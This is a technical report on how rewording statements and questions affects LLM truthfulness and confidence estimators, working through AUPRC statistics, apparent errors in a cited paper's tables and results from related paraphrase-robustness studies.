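A rough calculation suggests that random choice of wording can't explain a variation of 5 to 10 points on the T-REx statements. If a researcher drew a completely new test set each time, with new facts as well as new wordings, the standard deviation of the AUPRC would be approximately

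$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

where A is the AUPRC and n is the number of positive items. With an AUPRC of .93 and 6,800 true statements, this gives .003, or 0.3 of a point. Ten such test sets would span about 1 point. Ten paraphrase sets should vary even less, because they all contain the same facts. Yet the smallest variation that Mahaut and colleagues report is 5 points.

The figures are more plausible for P(I know). Mistral-7B answered about 12% to 14% of the 2,800 questions correctly, so only 340 to 390 items were positive. The formula gives a standard deviation of at most 2.7 points, whatever the AUPRC. The reported value of 3 is close to this, although still high for rewordings of the same questions.

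One possible explanation is that the 5% to 10% range describes only the questions. Another is that Mahaut and colleagues scored the paraphrased statements on a smaller sample. They might also have measured the variation from the AUPRC on the original wordings, in which case the variation includes the mean shift.

If the ten sets agreed with each other to within a point but all scored 5 to 10 points below the originals, the choice of paraphrases would barely matter, but the estimators would still have lost accuracy when the wording changed. A user whose sentences don't follow the T-REx templates should then expect the lower score. Reporting each set's AUPRC next to the original would show whether this happened.

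### Errors in the published tables

The precision of .32 for verbalized confidence on statements also appears in the appendix for surrogate token probability, but it is impossible on the test set that the paper describes. Reaching 90% recall requires accepting 6,120 of the 6,800 true statements. At a precision of .32, the accepted group would contain about 19,100 statements, but the whole test set has only 13,600. Accepting every false statement along with those 6,120 true ones would still give a precision of .47.

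A test set with two false statements for each true one would come close, with a floor of .33. A lower share of true statements would also explain why sequence probability has a precision of only .36 at 90% recall for Falcon-40B, although the main text describes sequence probability as consistently better than chance.

It would also remove most of another discrepancy. The probe's precision for Falcon-40B is .60, .77 and .87 at recall levels of 90%, 70% and 50%. The highest AUPRC consistent with these values is about .90, but the PopQA comparison implies .96. Converting the precision values from a set that is 32% true to one that is 50% true raises the limit to about .94. The remaining difference is small, but rounding doesn't fully explain it.

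According to the main text, verbalized confidence is competitive with the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the appendix, however, the precision of verbalized confidence for this model is .32, .31 and .30, no better than an uninformative score, while the probe's is .56, .71 and .83. A different mix of statements can't explain this discrepancy.

The corresponding table for questions has a copying error. All twelve values for Falcon-40B are identical to those in the table for statements, so its real results on questions are missing. The error seems to have affected the discussion too. The appendix calls Falcon-40B the best model for P(I know) and gives a maximum precision of around 60% at 90% recall "in both settings", but without the copied row, the maximum for questions is 27%.

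The remaining rows also make it harder to accept that the best probe scored only .1 lower on questions than on statements. By the same reasoning, the precision values for those seven models limit their AUPRC on questions to about .71, which is .25 below the best score on T-REx. The gap could be as small as .1 only if Falcon-40B did far better than all the others.

The share of questions that the models answered correctly is also uncertain, because the reported figures differ. The description of the data gives a range of about 11% to 27%, but a later passage gives 14% for Mistral-7B, the model with the fewest correct answers, and 23% for Falcon-40B-Instruct, the model with the most. The precision of uninformative scores, which is the baseline for AUPRC and should equal this share, ranges from 7% to 21%. This affects how good a score looks, since an AUPRC of .20 would be nearly three times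 the baseline for a model that got 7% right, but below the baseline for one that got 21% right.

The version of Mahaut and colleagues' paper in the ACL proceedings contains the same values and the same copied row. These errors mainly affect the level of the AUPRCs. They affect the comparison between paraphrase sets less, because every set of statements has the same labels and therefore the same floor. But the plots and tables may come from different versions of the test data, so anyone building on the result should recompute it.

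### Labels for reworded questions

Rewording a question can also change its label for P(I know). In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, models gave one consistent answer to fewer questions as the researchers added paraphrases.

Mahaut and colleagues don't state whether they checked the models' answers again after rewording the questions. The instructions for their code (Amazon Science, 2024) suggest that they didn't. One script tests whether a model answers each question correctly and stores the result as a label, and a separate script adds the paraphrases as an extra column. However, they could have run the first script again on the paraphrases.

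If the paraphrases kept the original questions' labels, the test can penalize a probe for a correct estimate. Suppose a model answers the original question incorrectly and the probe gives it a P(I know) of .2. A paraphrase then leads the model to the correct answer, and the probe's estimate rises to .8. This estimate is better, but under the old label it counts as a high score for a question the model can't answer. Some of the 3-point standard deviation for Mistral-7B could therefore come from outdated labels.

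Updating the labels solves this problem but lets the prevalence vary between paraphrase sets. AUPRC's floor equals the prevalence, so 28 more correct answers among 2,800 questions would raise it by .01. A researcher could report results under both sets of labels, along with the prevalence in each paraphrase set. Reporting AUROC would also help, because its floor stays at .5 whatever the prevalence.

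### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-set experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Later researchers have measured how accuracy changes after rewording, but most used a single reworded test set or a few fixed types of rewording. Their results can show the average change but give little information about the spread between random sets.

Scores can be nearly the same across paraphrase sets and still be far below the score on the original wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained models on incorrect answers and looked for a direction in their hidden states that indicates honesty. The direction, found using the original wording of TruthfulQA questions, achieved an AUROC of at least .9997 on data of that kind. On 106 other questions, reworded by swapping words, changing the sentence structure,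 or back-translation, the AUROC fell to between .52 and .59. For any one model, the three types of rewording differed by less than .02, so the method would have looked stable if only the reworded sets had been compared. These models had unusual training, and the drop may not carry over to ordinary ones.

A probe in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) was much less affected by rewording. It was trained on the original answers to TruthfulQA questions and tested on reworded answers to questions it had not seen. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC on the reworded answers was .926, a reported loss of 7.2%, which implies a starting value of about .998. The rewordings were made with fixed templates, which is a milder test than free paraphrasing. Haller and colleagues found that, with every probing method they used, the gap between true and false statements shrank as the wording became less like the model's training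 text. Differences in how unfamiliar the new wording was may therefore explain part of the difference between studies, but the studies also differ in their models' training and their choice of questions.

The effect of rewording also depends on the dataset. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) studies a method that returns a set of possible answers and aims to include the correct one 90% of the time. With a standard scoring rule, the actual rate on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, rose from 90.4% to 99.0% when the researchers reworded the whole test set. It rose from 89.4% to 99.2% on medical exam questions, but hardly moved on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A rate above the target usually means that the sets include more wrong answers than necessary. With a rule designed to account for paraphrases, the rate stayed within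 about a point of 90% on all three datasets. Unlike AUPRC, this rate depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so it can change even if the ranking doesn't.

All ten of Mahaut and colleagues' sets came from one paraphrase generator, and changing the generator can matter too. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could recognize passages from books it may have been trained on when they appeared among paraphrases. With the same passages each time, the AUROC was .74 with paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, .81 with Qwen 3.5 9B and .85 with Gemma 4 26B. This task has nothing to do with truth, and the scores are for whole books, of which there were only about 24, so a few books could have caused much of the difference. Still, the gap of .11 is larger than the whole variation that Mahaut and colleagues report, and drawing more sets from one generator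 would not show how much results differ between generators.

Some study designs can't show how much results vary from one paraphrase set to another. *GRADE* (2026), which introduces a method for predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly, uses only one paraphrase per question. *RoParQ* (2025) uses three, but it calculates the standard deviation of accuracy separately for each question and then averages the results. This average measures how much accuracy varies within individual questions, and it can be high even if total accuracy is the same in every set.

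*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) has a closer equivalent, though it varies the prompt and not the facts being tested. It reports the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy over four prompts. The researchers also resample the test questions many times and recalculate the gap to show how precisely they measured it. The same procedure would help with paraphrase sets, because a range based on only ten AUPRCs is itself uncertain. It wouldn't show what happens with other datasets or models, as the researchers note about their own results.

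*Say It Another Way* (2025) tested Falcon-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Mahaut and colleagues used. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose by 6% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. The rise was statistically significant under a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change per question differs from zero. For many other combinations of model and rewording on MMLU, the change in accuracy was not significant, even though the models had changed their answers, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

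## How far does the probability of a single statement move?

A score for the whole test set can hide such changes. Mahaut and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on the T-REx statements, whose AUPRC had stayed stable. For each fact, they calculated the standard deviation of the trained probe's truth probabilities across the surviving paraphrases, about eight on average. They reasoned that a model that has stored a fact independently of its wording should be equally confident in every paraphrase.

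In every model, the probabilities of many facts changed little or not at all across rewordings. Many others varied strongly, with standard deviations of up to .5, and a very few reached .7. Falcon-7B-Instruct was the least stable model and Mistral-7B the most stable. The results appear only as a plot, without the share of facts above any given value, so "many" can't be converted to a percentage. The analysis covered only the probe, because it had performed best, so it is unknown how much the other estimators' probabilities vary when a fact is reworded.

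Stability and accuracy were only loosely related. Falcon-7B-Instruct did have the least accurate probe on the original statements. But Mistral-7B, whose scores varied least under rewording, had a less accurate probe than the larger models, and its probe lost the most accuracy on the recast PopQA statements.

### How large can the standard deviation be?

A standard deviation of .5 may sound moderate, but it is close to the maximum. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the mean of the squared scores can't exceed the mean score, m. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², which gives

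$$\text{variance} \le m - m^2 = m(1-m) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The standard deviation is therefore at most .5. It reaches .5 only when half the scores are 0 and the other half are 1.

This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of scores, n. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, which raises the ceiling, especially for small n. (Of two popular Python libraries, NumPy divides by n by default and pandas by n − 1.)

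| Number of wordings | Highest possible value, dividing by n | Highest possible value, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .50 | .71 |
| 3 | .47 | .58 |
| 4 | .50 | .58 |
| 8 | .50 | .53 |

With eight paraphrases, a value of .5 means that the probe scored about half of them near 0 and the rest near 1. A value of .7 is impossible with eight paraphrases under either formula. It requires the n − 1 formula and exactly two paraphrases, with scores about .99 apart. The few facts at .7 therefore probably had only two paraphrases left after filtering. They are weak evidence of extreme instability, because a single paraphrase that changed the meaning could produce the whole difference.

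This explanation assumes that the scores stay between 0 and 1. Mahaut and colleagues label the plotted quantity "normalized P(T)" but don't explain the normalization or say which formula they used. The probe's output already lies between 0 and 1, so rescaling it seems unnecessary. If they stretched the scores beyond that range, a fact with eight paraphrases could reach .7, and .5 would be less extreme than it looks.

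The maximum possible standard deviation also depends on the mean. If a fact's scores average .9, their standard deviation can be no higher than .30 (dividing by n), and if they average .99, no higher than .10. Some facts may have little spread simply because the probe scores them near 0 or 1 on average.

### One fact with eight wordings

The scores in this example are invented.

| Wording | Truth probability |
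|---|---|
| The Louvre is located in Paris. | .98 |
| You can find the Louvre in Paris. | .96 |
| Paris is where the Louvre is. | .95 |
| The Louvre is situated in Paris. | .92 |
| Paris is home to the Louvre. | .90 |
| The Louvre stands in Paris. | .85 |
| The Louvre has its home in Paris. | .60 |
| It is in Paris that the Louvre stands. | .24 |

The mean is .80 and the standard deviation is .24, or .26 with the n − 1 formula. Most of the spread comes from the last wording, since the standard deviation of the other seven scores is .12. A researcher can't tell from the standard deviation alone whether a fact has one odd wording or is unstable throughout, and so should look at the individual scores of the least stable facts.

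The gap between the highest and lowest scores is .74, about three times the standard deviation. For any eight scores, the gap is between two and four times the standard deviation (calculated by dividing by n). A within-fact spread of .10 therefore means the highest- and lowest-scoring wordings differ by between .20 and .40.

A standard deviation also doesn't show how often a decision would change. If a user accepts every statement that scores at least .5, seven of the eight Louvre sentences pass. A fact with four wordings at .74 and four at .26 has the same standard deviation, .24, but half of its wordings fail. With four wordings at 1.00 and four at .52, the standard deviation is again .24, but all eight pass. Counting changed answers can therefore give a very different impression of a model than measuring changes in probability.

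### The same fact in another language

Mahaut and colleagues also compared the probe's scores for English statements with its scores for French and Polish translations. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the statements in the same order. For Falcon-40B-Instruct, the correlation was .92 between English and French and .87 between English and Polish. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the correlations were .67 and .35.

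Mistral-7B, the most stable model under English paraphrasing, had correlations of only .67 and .58. Its developers had not explicitly trained it on French or Polish, so the low correlations may reflect its weakness in those languages more than sensitivity to wording.

A rank correlation can be perfect even if every French score is .20 lower than its English counterpart. A Friedman test can detect such a shift because it checks whether scores in one language tend to rank above those in another for the same facts. Its results were statistically significant for every model. But with thousands of statements, even a tiny consistent shift would be significant, so the test doesn't show how far a typical probability moved.

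### Forecasts

A forecast is a truth probability for a statement about the future. Without waiting for the outcome, researchers can reword the statement and check whether the forecast changes.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each of 104 forecasting questions, then removed the invalid ones by hand. One question was whether Cavendish bananas would fall below 50% of global banana exports by 2035, and one paraphrase was whether their contribution would drop under 50% before 2035. The models reasoned step by step and then gave a probability. The researchers took the median probability from several runs of each wording and recorded the largest gap between any two wordings of the same question.

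The average gap was .13 for GPT-4 and .21 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap exceeded .20 on 12.5% of questions for GPT-4 and 30.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Exactly the same question was also asked four times to measure the effect of chance, which explained less than a fifth of the gaps above .20.

They then tried to make the forecasts agree by telling the models to restate each question in a standard form and answer that version. The share of gaps above .20 instead rose slightly, to 14.4% for GPT-4 and 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo, partly because the models didn't always restate paraphrases of the same question in the same way.

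Paleka and colleagues repeated the check in 2024 with pairs of wordings, using the measure of guaranteed betting profit described earlier. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed on 56% of pairs based on questions from forecasting platforms and 53% of pairs based on news articles. The average profit was .07 for the first set and .06 for the second. Forecasts of .50 and .75 for the same event would give a profit of .07. But the profit grows roughly with the square of the gap between the two forecasts, so a few very large gaps could account for much of the average.

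These failure rates don't show that o1-mini was less stable than GPT-4. Near the ends of the scale, even a small gap counts as a failure, such as the one between forecasts of .99 and .96, which is far below the .20 that Fluri and colleagues counted as a strong violation. The two studies also used different questions, and taking the median of several runs removes some of the random variation.

### How much would the forecast move anyway?

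A forecast that a model produces by sampling text can change even when the question's wording stays the same. Two studies from September 2026 measured this variation. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* ran a forecasting system five times on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation across runs averaged .041 per question with GPT-5.4 and .039 with GPT-5.4-mini. *The Corroboration Illusion* used the median of five samples from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as each forecast. Between two runs on the same questions, the forecasts changed by .06 on average, and 12% of the predictions flipped.

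Both results show why a paraphrase test needs a comparison with repeated runs, although neither measures the effect of rewording a question. If random variation and wording act independently, their variances add. Suppose the standard deviation is .05 across wordings and .04 across repeated runs of one wording. The part due to wording is then √(.05² − .04²), or .03. If the standard deviation across wordings is .24, the same correction hardly changes it.

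GPT-4's average gap of .13 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly .05 to .07 across three or four wordings. That is not much more than the variation between repeated runs of the newer GPT-5.4. The large gaps are better evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the repeated-question test ruled out chance as their main cause.

The trained probe doesn't sample any text, so it gives the same sentence the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The spread that Mahaut and colleagues found must therefore come from differences between the paraphrases, including any that changed the meaning.

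### Probabilities based on evidence in the prompt

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gave models evidence in the prompt and measured the probabilities they assigned to three competing hypotheses. The scenarios came from a simulation with known rules, so the correct probabilities could be calculated exactly. Each hypothesis had its own answer code, and Dixon adjusted the model's probabilities for the three codes using a calibration formula fitted on 240 other scenarios.

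He changed the presentation of the same information in two ways, by paraphrasing the prompt and by putting the evidence before the definitions of the hypotheses. He tested 24 scenarios, measuring each twice. He counted two sets of probabilities as equivalent if their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical sets, stayed within a margin fixed in advance. He lists one of the two models as "GPT-4.0-mini", but its date matches GPT-4o-mini.

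| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini within the margin | "GPT-4.0-mini" within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence moved before the definitions | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Moving the evidence had a larger effect than rewording it. A test that only paraphrases short statements would miss this, because a sentence such as "The Louvre is in Paris" has no separate evidence to move. But with only 24 scenarios, a few unusual cases could change these percentages noticeably. The percentages also don't show how far the probabilities moved when they fell outside the margin.

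For comparison, Dixon changed the information itself in 12 scenarios per model. Contradictory evidence moved the probabilities of the answer codes more than three times as far as an irrelevant sentence did. After calibration, the probabilities moved in the correct direction 95.8% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and every time for the other model. The models' stability was therefore not merely a failure to respond to evidence.

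He also gives an example of how a stable probability can look unstable. Suppose a model gives "urgent review" a probability of .45 and "immediate escalation" .15, and a reworded prompt changes these to .20 and .40. Anyone who tracks only the first phrase sees a large drop, but both phrases mean that urgent action is needed, and their total is .60 each time. The same can happen with surrogate token probability if a researcher records only "Yes" while the model shifts some probability to "True" or "Correct".

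### Changed answers

Many studies of rewording compare a model's answers and don't measure probabilities. If a model gives one answer a probability of .51 and another .49, a tiny shift can change which one it writes, whereas a fall from .99 to .60 leaves the answer unchanged. The rate of changed answers therefore can't be used to calculate how much the probability of a single fact varies across wordings.

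Faghih and colleagues always used the most probable next token, so sampling could not cause differences between answers. Besides the mismatch rate, they report the share of questions with conflicting results. A maths problem has conflicting results if a model was right on some wordings and wrong on others. Factual questions have a third possible result, "not attempted". The table gives their figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

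| Model | SimpleQA mismatch | SimpleQA conflicting results | GSM8K mismatch | GSM8K conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.1% | 8.2% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.8% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.0% | 35.5% | 4.1% | 16.5% |

Conflicts are usually much more common than mismatches, because a single deviating paraphrase causes a conflict, while a mismatch requires the original wording to disagree with the majority. Every mismatch is also a conflict, so the conflict and mismatch figures for Qwen3-0.6B on SimpleQA can't both be right under these definitions.

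On GSM8K, the larger Qwen3 models were much more consistent than the smaller ones. On SimpleQA, the pattern was less clear, partly because of how the results were classified. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 1% of the original questions correctly, yet almost half had conflicting results. Most of these conflicts were probably between a wrong answer and no answer. The classification also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because both count as "incorrect".

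Some models answered a further 30% of questions correctly under at least one rewording but not under the original wording. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models stored knowledge they couldn't retrieve reliably. But each paraphrase gives a model another chance to guess correctly, so the figure overstates how much knowledge the models stored.

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) reworded each prompt several times, again used the most probable next token, and calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one, whether or not it was correct. With ten wordings, a score of .20 means the most common answer appeared only twice.

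Flouro and Chadwick report an average agreement of 23.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, rising to 55.9% after they removed about a third of its parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model. In a second test in the same paper, with ten paraphrases per prompt, agreement rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% on 50 maths problems and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on 50 factual questions. The factual questions are the closest to the statements that Mahaut and colleagues tested. Flouro and Chadwick work for a company developing this compression method, with a patent pending.

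Low agreement doesn't always mean that the content of the answers changed. Flouro and Chadwick say that the original model's maths answers varied in format, so some of the answers that disagreed may have been the same result written differently. Answers can also agree and be wrong. When asked to name the largest planet, the compressed model answered "the sun" for six of the ten wordings.

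## How can AUPRC stay stable while single probabilities move?

AUPRC depends only on how the true and false statements rank against each other, so many changes in the scores don't affect it. The changes that do affect it nearly cancel out in a large test set if they are unrelated to each other. A loss of accuracy that is equal across all paraphrase sets also won't make AUPRC differ between them. Mahaut and colleagues report that AUPRC is stable while scores for individual facts are not, but they don't work out how the two fit together. The arithmetic below is this report's own.

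### AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores

*Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (2022) writes average precision entirely in terms of comparisons between scores. For each true statement, count the true statements that score at least as high (including itself) and divide by the number of all statements that score at least as high. The average of these fractions is the AUPRC:

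$$AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\#\{j \in T : s_j \ge s_i\}}{\#\{j \in T \cup F : s_j \ge s_i\}}$$

Here T and F are the sets of true and false statements, n is the number of true statements, and s is a statement's score. The scores appear only in comparisons, so only their order affects AUPRC. Swapping two true statements in the ranking also leaves AUPRC unchanged.

The table shows four changes to the six statements from the AUPRC explanation.

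| Statement | Original | True statements reshuffled | All scores halved | Narrow range | Narrow range, F1 raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (true) | .95 | .55 | .475 | .506 | .506 |
| T2 (true) | .80 | .95 | .400 | .505 | .505 |
| T3 (true) | .55 | .80 | .275 | .503 | .503 |
| F1 (false) | .60 | .60 | .300 | .504 | .507 |
| F2 (false) | .30 | .30 | .150 | .502 | .502 |
| F3 (false) | .10 | .10 | .050 | .501 | .501 |
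| **AUPRC** | **.917** | **.917** | **.917** | **.917** | **.639** |
| **Scores of at least .5** | **4** | **4** | **0** | **6** | **6** |

In the reshuffled column, T1's probability falls from near 1 to just above 0.5. The AUPRC stays the same because T2 and T3 now rank first and second, and T1 is now where T3 used to rank.

Halving every score doesn't change the AUPRC either, but a user who accepts statements at .5 or above would reject all six instead of accepting four. If rewording halved every truth probability in a test set, the set-to-set spread and the mean shift in AUPRC would both be zero.

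The last two columns show that, conversely, an estimator's AUPRC can be unstable even though its probabilities hardly move. The scores there lie close together, so a rise of only .003 puts F1 above all three true statements and lowers the AUPRC to .639.

When scores are tied, AUPRC depends on the software used to compute it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that if the software joins the points of the curve with straight lines, a constant score gets an area of (1 + prevalence)/2. On a test set where half the statements are true, that is .75 instead of .5. Such software could report a gain in accuracy if a model gave almost every reworded statement the same confidence.

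Changes near the top of the ranking affect AUPRC more than changes near the bottom. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that correcting a ranking mistake raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but tends to raise AUPRC more at higher scores. In the original column, moving F1 just above T2 would lower AUPRC by .111, while moving F2 just above T3 would lower it by only .050. Either move would lower AUROC by .111. Rewordings that mostly reorder low-scoring statements can therefore leave AUPRC almost unchanged.

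The size of the test set matters even more. Changing one score damages a perfect ranking most when it moves a false statement from the bottom to the top. This lowers the AUPRC from 1 to .639 with three true statements, to .983 with 308, and to .999 with 6,800. Thousands of scores would have to move in a coordinated way to have a large effect.

### Independent changes average out

A hypothetical test set has 6,800 true and 6,800 false statements. Every false statement scores .20 under every wording, and 72% of the true statements always score 1. The other 28% (1,904 facts) score 1 under half of their wordings and 0 under the other half. Each of these facts has a within-fact spread of .5, the highest possible when the spread is calculated by dividing by the number of scores.

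In any random paraphrase set, about half of the unstable facts score 0, which is 14% of all the true statements. The other 86% rank above every false statement, so their precision is 1. The 14% come last, where the user has accepted the whole test set and precision is .5. The AUPRC is therefore

$$.86 \times 1 + .14 \times .5 = .93$$

This matches the probe's average on the original T-REx statements. Between two paraphrase sets, about 950 facts switch from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. But roughly as many switch up as down, so the number of true statements at the bottom has a standard deviation of only about 22. This gives the AUPRC a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, so ten sets would typically span about half a point.

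The scores in this example are invented and more extreme than real ones, so the T-REx results may look different. But the example shows that AUPRC can be high and very stable even when more than a quarter of the true facts are as unstable as they can be.

The same reasoning works for less extreme facts. Choose a threshold, and let q be the chance that a randomly drawn paraphrase of a true statement scores above it. In each paraphrase set, the statement counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, which has a variance of q(1 − q). The researcher draws each statement's paraphrase separately, so the variances add. Dividing the total by the number of true statements, N, to get a share divides the variance by N²:

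$$\text{Var}(\text{share above the threshold}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1-q_i)$$

The product q(1 − q) is largest when q is .5, where it equals .25. The standard deviation of the share can therefore never exceed

$$\frac{.5}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the Louvre example, seven of the eight wordings scored above .5, so q was 7/8. If all 6,800 true statements in a test set behaved like this, the share above .5 would have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, even though each fact's scores had a standard deviation of .24, or 24 percentage points.

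The table gives the worst case for the two datasets. PopQA has two rows because models answered between 11% and 27% of its 2,800 test questions correctly. The last column is the standard deviation times 3.08, because the highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart.

| Test set | Positive items | Highest standard deviation | Typical span of ten sets at that value |
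|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 6,800 | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| PopQA, 27% correct | 756 | 1.8 points | 5.6 points |
| PopQA, 11% correct | 308 | 2.8 points | 8.8 points |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same variance formula for a model that gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. He also shows why using the results for individual questions is better than comparing overall scores. With 100 questions and five runs, he estimates the variance once from the five overall scores and once from the results on each question. Over many simulations, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

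The pool of surviving paraphrases is also finite, so a researcher who has scored all of them knows each q exactly and can calculate the spread of the share without drawing any sets. Mahaut and colleagues had these scores for the probe on T-REx and used them to measure the within-fact spread.

### From one threshold to the whole curve

The share of true statements above a threshold is the recall at that threshold, which is only a proxy for AUPRC here. AUPRC combines recall and precision at every threshold, and it also changes when the probabilities of false statements change. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives an approximate variance for average precision that depends on the scores of both positive and negative items. Because false statements ranked near the top lower AUPRC so much, it could in principle vary more than recall at any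 one threshold.

Statistical work on AUPRC suggests that the stand-in gives the right order of magnitude. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, tested several ways to estimate the margin of error for an AUPRC. One was the formula already applied to the T-REx result, √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the AUPRC and n is the number of positive items. Its maximum is .5/√n, reached when A is .5, the same maximum as for recall.

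Boyd and colleagues simulated 10,000 test sets for each of several sizes and score distributions, so they knew the true AUPRC and could check how often each method's 95% interval contained it. Intervals based on the formula contained the true value at least 95% of the time and were usually somewhat wider than necessary. Intervals from two more laborious methods, the bootstrap (resampling the test items) and ten-fold cross-validation (splitting the data into ten parts), contained it too rarely, particularly when there were few positive items.

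Their test sets contained new items each time, whereas paraphrase sets reword the same facts. Wang separates such effects with a standard result, the law of total variance. If a researcher drew new facts and new wordings, the variance of the AUPRC would be the variance due to the choice of facts plus the average variance due to the choice of wordings. Neither part can be negative, so the wording part can't exceed the total. This limit applies directly to AUPRC, without using recall as a substitute, but it covers the average wording variance over possible sets of facts, not the variance for one particular set.

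Clémençon and Vayatis proved in 2009 that the whole precision-recall curve approaches its true shape as the data grow, with errors that become approximately normal, so the averaging isn't limited to one threshold. But approximations that work with thousands of items can fail with a few hundred. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a warning by Bowyer and colleagues that standard error bars can mislead on benchmarks of a few hundred items. Most of the models answered only a few hundred PopQA questions correctly.

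### Why P(I know) may have varied most

The probe's AUPRC may have varied most for P(I know) because few answers were correct, which left fewer positive items over which changes in single probabilities could average out. The worst-case spans for PopQA, 5.6 to 8.8 points, fall within the 5 to 10 points that Mahaut and colleagues report. If this explanation is right, the probe's estimates for questions need not be less stable than its estimates for statements.

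Mistral-7B's standard deviation of 3 points is slightly above the ceiling of 2.7, but it is imprecise because it was calculated from only ten sets. If the AUPRCs are normally distributed, it is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2.1 to 5.5. The 3 points are also the highest of up to forty values for P(I know), from five estimators and eight models, and the highest of many imprecise values is usually an overestimate.

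The formula that Boyd and colleagues tested may also explain why the probe varied more than the other estimators of P(I know), most of which scored close to or below the floor. With 340 positive items, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for an AUPRC of .12 and 2.7 points for an AUPRC of .50. An estimator that has learned something about the questions can also lose more accuracy than one that scores near the floor.

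These values all either assume the worst case or include the effect of drawing new questions. Rewording alone should cause less variation, unless it changed the models' answers and the researchers updated the labels. So the number of positive items probably explains much of the difference between questions and statements, but not necessarily all 3 points.

### When changes are not independent

On T-REx, even the worst case for recall is well below the reported 5 to 10 points. Test set size could explain the difference only if the sets were much smaller, with at most about 950 true statements for a typical span of 5 points and at most about 240 for a span of 10 points.

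Mahaut and colleagues may also use "variation" in two senses, because the largest variation in their appendix is only about 3 percentage points. The larger figure may include the mean shift.

Another possibility is that many scores moved together. Changes cancel out only if they are unrelated. If something about a particular paraphrase set pushed most of its true statements down, the losses would add up. When the results for any two true statements have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the share above a threshold is approximately

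$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \rho}$$

where σ is the standard deviation for a single statement, at most .5. With 6,800 statements and no correlation, the highest possible value is 0.6 points. With a correlation of only .01, it is 5 points. Doubling the size of the test set would barely reduce this, because ρ stays the same. A correlation of about .001 would be enough for ten sets to span 5 points.

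Wang similarly warns that his formula holds when each question has its own random seed, but not when the randomness comes from training the model, because a training run affects the answers to every question. In a paraphrase test, retraining the probe for each set would likewise affect the probabilities of all its statements. So would rewording the instruction for each set, because every statement in the set would share the new instruction.

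Mahaut and colleagues did neither. They also drew a paraphrase at random for each item, which prevents another kind of shared movement. If they had used every item's first paraphrase for one set and every item's last for another, whole sets would have been affected if the generator's later paraphrases tended to differ more from the original. Later paraphrases don't always have this problem. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, average accuracy was .54 on both the first and the last of five paraphrases. With independent draws and fixed probes, smaller test sets or a broader meaning of "variation" are more likely explanations than shared movement between the sets.

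### Losses common to every paraphrase set

A loss common to all the paraphrases, such as one caused by departing from the T-REx templates, doesn't average out. The AUPRC of paraphrase set k is

$$A_k = A_{\text{original}} + \text{mean shift} + e_k$$

where e_k is the amount by which that set differs from the average set. The set-to-set spread depends only on e_k. Adding more statements makes e_k smaller but leaves the mean shift intact, so a large test set can make an estimator look extremely stable at a lower level of accuracy.

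*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found this pattern in the accuracy of 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing each question's wording from the original and five paraphrases. They then compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with the middle half of its 1,000 results. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the original accuracy was above that range for 28 models, within it for five and below it for one. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

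Meanwhile, many individual answers changed. On average, the models gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The models always chose the most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

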